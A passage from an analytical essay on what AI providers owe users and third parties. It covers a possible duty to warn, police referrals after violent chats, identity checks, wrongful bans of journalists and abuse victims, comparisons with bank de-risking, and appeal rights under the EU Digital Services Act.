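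Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school in Tumbler Ridge, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT acted as a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether a court should create a comparable duty for AI companies.

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks courts should create a narrow duty. A provider may have special knowledge of a threat, as Poddar's therapist did, and can act on it more easily because it owes its users much less confidentiality. *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) proposes that the duty should arise only after a system has flagged a user and a human has reviewed the case. Courts could then ask what the company knew and whether it did enough, without first deciding whether a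 chatbot is a product.

Lior also sets out the difficulties, starting with how badly even clinicians predict violence. A therapist has dozens of patients, while a provider has hundreds of millions of users, so a provider afraid of being sued would report many harmless people. Often the user names no victim, so it's unclear whom to warn. A broad duty could push companies to monitor their users more, or to stop monitoring so that they never learn anything they would have to act on. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate ignorance. Courts would then have to distinguish companies that do this from a provider that makes itself unable to read recordings in order to protect its users' sources.

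The narrow version seems reasonable, mainly because it adds no new monitoring. It would cover Tumbler Ridge, where people at OpenAI had reviewed the conversations, although the public record so far doesn't show that Van Rootselaar had named anyone she meant to kill. Doe's case is closer to *Tarasoff* because she was an identifiable target. But she had warned OpenAI herself, so she would have learned nothing from a warning and needed the company to act against the account.

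A duty to warn would be strange in the case of the man looking for his former partner. The provider may learn her name from the recordings but not where she lives now. To warn her directly, it would have to run the search it had just refused to run for him. The police can find her with less risk, which is one reason to tell them instead.

### Referrals to the police

Providers already report some users without being required to. OpenAI says it may refer a user even if they have not spelled out the target, means and timing of an attack. On 30 October 2026, it announced that it had made over 200 referrals in the third quarter and that they were helping to disrupt violent plots.

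Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or involved threats to particular people. Two hundred is small next to the number of ChatGPT users, but without those details, readers can't tell whether OpenAI reports too many users or too few. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027.

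OpenAI linked to two news stories as evidence. In one, Brazilian authorities accuse a farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies the accusation and complains that OpenAI handed over the man's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If the accusation is true, the referral did much more for the boy than a ban could have, because a ban could not have kept his father away from him. The other story, about cyberstalking in Florida, is closer to Doe's situation.

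Anthropic has made referrals too. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the arrest of a Florida woman. She allegedly told Claude on 26 September that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and its reviewers reported them. She later said she used AI like a diary. Prosecutors charged her with a felony under a Florida law against written threats. According to TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026), the law covers threats made in a way that lets another person see them, so her lawyer could argue that a private chat doesn't qualify.

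It's hard to blame Anthropic for reporting a threat from a woman who had a new gun. The referral also went to the people she had allegedly threatened, so it warned them. But nobody can tell whether she would have hurt anyone, and people who write about violent thoughts to get rid of them now have a reason to stop.

On 3 December, 21 prosecutors wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies, asking them to have people review high-risk conversations about guns and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They also complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who plan to harm others (ABC News, *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence*, 2026). Including crisis teams is useful because armed police are not always the best people to respond to someone in distress.

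OpenAI is also adding milder responses. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which the user is fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats. A user who loses one chat has less reason to go elsewhere than one who loses the account, and the provider can still notice if the user's behavior gets worse. But the user also keeps a tool that may help them cause harm in ways the provider misses.

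### What a warning would mean for a source

If his interview had leaked, Aksu would have needed a different kind of warning, so that he could change his phone number and tell the people he had mentioned to be careful. Otter would naturally have contacted Kine, who knew how to reach Aksu over Signal. A provider that discovers a leak should therefore quickly tell the user exactly which recordings got out, so that the user can warn the people in them. EU data protection law similarly requires a provider that only processes recordings for a customer to tell the customer about a breach, and the customer must usually tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

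The provider could do harm by contacting the source directly. It would first have to identify him from the recording. A message from an unfamiliar company might look like phishing, as Otter's survey did to Kine. If his government reads his email, the warning would also reveal that he had talked to a reporter.

Involving the police is riskier still, because a referral normally includes some of what the user wrote or uploaded, and a reporter's account may contain much that other people said in confidence. If a classifier flagged an interview in which an activist talks about armed resistance, and a nervous reviewer referred it to the police, the government would receive material that prosecutors would generally need the Attorney General's approval to demand. The law may do little to prevent this. The Stored Communications Act restricts when companies may disclose users' messages, with an exception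 for emergencies, but Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

Referred material can also reach a foreign government. The Brazilian referral went through the FBI to the government of the country where the user lived. That was probably right for a man suspected of planning to kill his son. But if a user lives in a country that persecutes dissidents, a similar referral could give that government his chats and the names in them.

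Sometimes the police are the dangerous users. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the person who had ChatGPT edit status reports about silencing China's critics was linked to Chinese law enforcement, and OpenAI judged the campaign "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". Reporting such a user to the Chinese police would make no sense. The same problem can arise on a small scale if the man looking for his former partner is a police officer in the town where she lives.

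A provider can reduce these risks by sending the police only the account information that identifies the user and shows the threat. When the person at risk has come forward, as Doe did, the provider can also ask her first whether she wants the police involved, unless there is no time. She may know something about the local police that the provider doesn't.

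## Who is wrongly turned away, and who decides?

The invented provider with 100 million users banned about 1,000 harmless people, even after human review. In reality, some harmless users are more likely to be banned than others. A student who wants help with her French will rarely trigger a classifier, but someone who works with descriptions of violence or surveillance may trigger it every week. Many people do that work to protect others, so wrongly banning them can also hurt third parties.

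### Harmless users who look dangerous

Reporters often look for people who would rather avoid them. A reporter investigating a militia might upload interviews in which members describe killings, then ask an assistant where their former commander lives. The reporter only wants to ask him questions, which he can refuse to answer, but a reviewer would see violent material and an attempt to locate a man in hiding. Usage policies allow for journalism, but a reviewer has to recognise it first, and the files may not mention an article or an editor.

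Human rights investigators collect many of the same details as the governments they investigate. A spreadsheet with the names, home towns and arrest dates of 400 Uyghurs could serve as evidence in court or as a police watch list. OpenAI banned a user who wanted help with a system to warn of travel by Uyghurs, and an investigator documenting that system would use many of the same words. The main difference is who will receive the result, and the provider usually can't see that.

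Defence lawyers work from evidence the police have collected, including wiretaps, recorded jail calls and threatening messages. A lawyer whose client faces a stalking charge may upload everything the client sent to the victim, and a classifier could easily mistake the client's threats for the lawyer's. The lawyer may also need to find a witness who has moved. Some caution about such searches makes sense, since a client could use his lawyer to find the victim. But courts and bar associations supervise lawyers, and are better placed to do so than a provider's reviewer.

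A woman who records her abuser is probably the hardest legitimate user to recognise. She may have twelve secretly recorded calls with a former partner, and so may a man who is trying to find his. Her recordings may be lawful even though they are secret, since California's consent rule has an exception for people gathering evidence of domestic violence. Her request is a better clue than her files, because she will probably ask for a dated list of his threats rather than every place he mentions. But an abuser could also ask for a list of his former partner's angriest remarks to use against her in court. And if Doe had pasted ChatGPT's reports about her into an assistant to ask for advice, her account would have contained the same text as her stalker's.

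A lawyer can show a licence, and a staff reporter can point to her newspaper. A freelancer or a victim of abuse often has nothing comparable, so a provider that asks for credentials will probably turn them away wrongly more often.

### How much reporters depend on transcription

The Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists in late 2024. It found that 49 percent used AI for transcription or captioning at least monthly, more than for any other task, and 8 percent did so daily. Only 25 percent were extremely concerned about accidentally exposing personal data, compared with 60 percent about public trust in journalism.

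A newer survey by Cision, a public relations software company, found that 41 percent of journalists used AI to transcribe or summarise interviews and other audio. The share who used no AI tools fell from 33 to 21 percent in a year, according to Press Gazette's *How journalists are using AI in 2026* (2026). The 41 percent doesn't mean that transcription has become less common, because the earlier survey had different respondents and questions. In Australia, 54 percent of 803 journalists used AI, up from 37 percent in 2024, and Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* lists transcription among the main uses.

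A reporter who lost her account could type up the recordings herself. An hour of speech usually takes about four hours to type, so twenty one-hour interviews would take her two working weeks. She could also run Whisper on her laptop, or open a personal account with whichever company accepted her. Many reporters already use their own accounts. Digiday's *Journalists are using generative AI tools without company oversight, study finds* reports that 42.3 percent of the journalists in a survey of 29 newsrooms used AI tools their employer had not licensed. Trint, which ran the survey, sells transcription software to newsrooms and so has an interest in the result, but the figure is plausible. A personal account usually lacks the protections a newsroom can negotiate, such as zero retention.

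### Interpreters with families in Xinjiang

The reporter could also hire a professional transcriber who signs a confidentiality agreement, which may be a good choice for an interview in English. For one in Uyghur, she would have very few people to choose from. Experienced translators told Coda Story, in an article apparently from 2022, that only 10 to 20 people in the world were able and willing to interpret publicly from Uyghur to English. Many more speak both languages, but they fear what might happen to them or their relatives in China.

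Rahima Mahmut, one of the few translators who work openly, lives in London. When she had cancer in 2013, the authorities refused passports to all nine of her siblings, despite a letter from her oncologist. Her family stopped answering her calls in late 2016. Zubayra Shamseden, another translator, said her whole family was under constant surveillance. Her brother is a political prisoner. Arslan Hidayat's relatives in China have had to distance themselves from him after police interviews. Two other translators spoke to Coda Story only anonymously.

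So a provider that refuses a reporter because her material looks risky may move part of the risk to an interpreter's family. The source is also at greater risk, because the interpreter now knows what he said and the Chinese police may be able to pressure the interpreter through relatives in Xinjiang. Software can't be pressured that way, but it makes mistakes that a fluent speaker would catch. The offline fallback is also weaker than it is in English, because Whisper doesn't support Uyghur, although some other free models do. For a long set of interviews, the safest arrangement may be to transcribe them offline and have an interpreter check only the passages the reporter wants to quote.

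### What banks did when they had to screen customers

Banks have screened customers for much longer than AI companies have. The law requires them to look for money laundering, terrorist financing and breaches of sanctions. Some have found it cheaper to drop a whole group of customers than to assess each one, a practice the industry calls de-risking.

British Muslim charities, many of which send aid to war zones, say this has happened to them. In a survey by the Muslim Charities Forum, 68 percent had difficulty opening bank accounts and 42 percent had lost banking services, according to Middle East Eye's *UK banking services withdrawn from four in 10 Muslim charities*. But Newsio's *Muslim charities still being debanked despite Farage furore* (2025) reports that only nineteen charities answered, so those percentages represent 13 and 8 charities. The forum attributed the low response to fear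 of bad publicity, which is possible, but charities with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply.

The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, ran a much larger survey and found that 42 percent of 2,500 charities had experienced banking problems, according to ICAEW's *Charity banking obstacles reach crisis point*. The share was still nearly two in five in the commission's latest survey of trustees, according to Muslim Charities Forum's *Strengthening Financial Inclusion Through Responsible Philanthropy* (2026). Many of these problems had nothing to do with terrorism, since ICAEW's list of complaints includes high charges and slow paperwork. But one trustee quoted by the Free Speech Union said that two banks had refused the charity and hinted that its work in Sierra Leone was "a problem".

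Whole countries have lost services as well. Large banks send money abroad through partners called correspondent banks. *On the Global Retreat of Correspondent Banks* (Rice, von Peter and Boar, 2020) found that the number of these partners fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, although the value of payments rose. The decline was steeper in countries with weak controls on illicit finance, where honest customers may have had few alternatives.

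Banks behave this way partly because keeping one terrorist financier as a customer can bring an enormous fine, while dropping a harmless charity costs them only some fees. AI providers have a similar incentive. A subscriber may pay $20 a month, but a lawsuit by a victim's family could cost millions, so a nervous provider would close any account that looked doubtful.

The comparison also fails because AI providers, unlike banks, have no general legal duty to screen out dangerous users. Being turned away by a bank tends to do more harm, since a charity can hardly pay its staff without an account, while a reporter refused a transcription service can still transcribe on her laptop. An AI provider can also often tell that a user is harmless from the content, which is more than the amounts, names and destinations that banks mostly see, but only by reading what other people said in confidence. The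 banking evidence is best taken as a warning of what could happen if courts or legislators made AI providers liable for every dangerous user they missed.

### Identity checks

Providers have started to ask some users to verify their identity. Anthropic began in April 2026 and added a "Verification Data" category to its privacy policy from 8 July. Depending on the method, it may collect an image of a government ID, the number and date of birth on it, a photo or video of the user, and a template of their facial geometry, according to ThePrint's *Claude maker Anthropic to ask some users for govt-issued IDs* (2026). The policy change applies only to consumer accounts, according to Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. OpenAI also occasionally asks for ID, and says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it can't make exceptions.

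It is unclear how many people the identity checks affect. Anthropic spokesperson Thariq Shihipar said they were for a "small subset of users" whose accounts the company had flagged but not banned, and that they gave those users a way to appeal, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes broader use, including checks when a user opens certain features and "routine platform integrity checks".

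An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic doesn't copy the images, but it can view them on Persona's system, for example during an appeal. It will disclose verification data if a valid legal demand requires it. The Next Web mentions a separate incident in which about 2,500 files of Persona data were found on an accessible government-authorised server, though their full contents are not known.

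For most people, an ID check is a modest intrusion, similar to opening a bank account. It is more serious for a user whose anonymity protects someone else. Suppose one of Coda Story's anonymous translators uses an assistant to work on a former detainee's testimony. Anyone who obtained the account records might find an invented name and an email address if the provider hadn't checked her ID, but if it had, they could find the translator's passport and face, and from there her relatives in Xinjiang. An ID check could also expose the source of a reporter who uses a pseudonym, since an investigator who knows which reporter wrote the chats can look at whom she met.

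Some exiles couldn't pass the identity check because Anthropic accepts only original, unexpired government documents, and China has often refused to renew the passports of Uyghurs abroad. The man looking for his former partner could pass it with his driving licence. The new policy exempts newsrooms with enterprise contracts but not freelancers with Pro accounts.

A wrongful flag can affect a reporter's source even if the reporter passes the check and keeps the account. ThePrint reports that Anthropic may use a conversation flagged for safety review to improve its models, even when the user has opted out of training. A reporter who opted out to protect an interview could lose that protection because a classifier misidentified the interview's topic.

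Identity records also make it easier to exclude people by nationality. In June 2026 US agencies ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reports that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify users' identities, so it withdrew both models. Shihipar said the ID policy was unrelated to that order. Still, a provider with every user's passport on file could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign nationals, including an exiled activist with a Chinese passport.

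### Whose decision it should be

Companies can normally choose their customers. Discrimination law forbids some reasons for refusal, but no general rule requires an AI provider to work for a private detective or an army. Supporters of this freedom argue that a provider's staff shouldn't have to help people they believe are dangerous, and that a user who dislikes one company's rules can try another.

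The usual objection is that a few firms make the best assistants, so together they could decide who may investigate whom. If they used similar classifiers, a reporter turned away by one firm might be turned away by all of them. The firms would also have a conflict of interest when the subject was an AI company. If OpenAI suddenly banned a reporter who was using its service to transcribe interviews with former OpenAI employees, she would have reason to worry, even if the cause was a classifier error.

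But serving everyone is also a decision, and it too affects who can investigate whom. When a provider transcribes intercepted calls for an intelligence agency, the agency can search the conversations of far more people, and those people get no help in finding out about it. The provider can't avoid responsibility for this by calling itself neutral. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, the term "any lawful use" would have left the decision to the department, which was also the user.

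This reply shows that a provider has to take some position, but not that its employees are good at judging people. It supports limits on particular conduct much better than it supports a general power to pick suitable users. If a provider bans a reporter because of the people she writes about, it has in effect judged her journalism, and she should have a way to challenge that.

### Reasons, appeals and outside review

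At present, appealing a ban mostly means asking the company to reconsider. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, which is about 3 percent of appeals and one in every 850 bans. These figures don't measure how often bans are wrong, because many of the banned accounts presumably belonged to spammers who didn't bother to appeal, and some harmless users may not have bothered either. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, the company's own Safeguards team handles appeals, and only someone logged in to the banned account can open the form. Banned users can usually export at least some of their data, which helps a reporter whose only transcripts are in the account.

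Users can't challenge a decision they don't know about. An investigator who isn't told that her request was downgraded may blame her evidence for the weaker answer. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised, after a backlash, to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns.

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users stronger rights, but they depend on the type of service. A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* gives cloud services as an example. An online platform is a hosting service that also makes the information available to the public, as a social network does.

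| Safeguard | Services it binds | Would a user banned over private chats or transcripts get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stated reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services | Probably, if the provider stores them |
| Free internal appeal, with human involvement (Article 20) | Online platforms, except most small ones | Probably not |
| Outside dispute body, whose decision is not binding (Article 21) | Online platforms, except most small ones | Probably not |

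Under Article 17, as printed in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a hosting service that closes an account must state the facts it relied on, the rule it applied, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. That would have given the recruiter banned for "Cyber Abuse" much more information about the ban. But the article applies when the provider objects to information the user supplied, so someone who loses an account because of their nationality or a failed ID check may not be covered.

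A transcription company that keeps its users' recordings looks like a hosting service under the EU's Digital Services Act, but lawyers disagree about chatbots. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores prompts, while acknowledging an opposing view that the model, not the user, supplies the text that matters. Lorente and Gardhouse accept that private chats are not an online platform, though they think public custom versions of ChatGPT are. Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA*, doubted that ChatGPT fits any of the Act's three main categories. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act.

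On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to meet extra obligations, such as assessing risks to fundamental rights (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the designation rests on the search function and leaves the status of ordinary chats open. The designation doesn't by itself give a banned user an outside body to turn to.

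British bank customers are better off in this respect. The Free Speech Union describes a case in which the Financial Ombudsman Service ordered Barclays to reopen a charity's account and pay it £400. For accounts opened since April 2026, banks must generally give 90 days' notice of closure and explain their reasons in detail. AI providers could voluntarily adopt similar protections, with an exception to the notice period for users who pose an urgent danger.

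### A voice for the third party

Normally only the user can appeal, even when the decision matters more to somebody else. Suppose Otter had closed Phelim Kine's account because a classifier flagged his interview with Mustafa Aksu. Kine might have wanted a reviewer to read the interview, since it would show that he was a reporter. Aksu might have preferred that Kine lose the account rather than have a reviewer read the interview. An outside review could make this worse by adding another reader. A provider could avoid the conflict by letting an editor or a press freedom group vouch for the reporter, without anyone opening the recording.

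A user's successful appeal may put another person in danger. EU law would have helped Doe somewhat when she reported the man whose account OpenAI had restored. It requires a hosting service to let anyone report illegal content, confirm that it received the report, and tell the person its decision and how to contest it. The service may reveal that person's identity to the user only where strictly necessary. But the procedure suits public posts better than chats, since Doe would have had to identify illegal material in an account she couldn't see.

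A provider that closes an account after such a report should also hear from the person who made the report before reversing the ban. She may know about a new threat or a court order, but she shouldn't have a veto, because some reports are malicious. Anthropic's separate privacy policy for non-users covers their rights over their data, but those rights don't give them a say in who keeps an account.

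Third parties who don't know that a provider has their words can't speak up. Microsoft let the Israeli ministry explain itself during the review of Unit 8200, while the Palestinians on the recordings had to rely on journalists and on groups such as Human Rights Watch. When a provider gives a large customer a hearing, it could also invite such groups to submit evidence.
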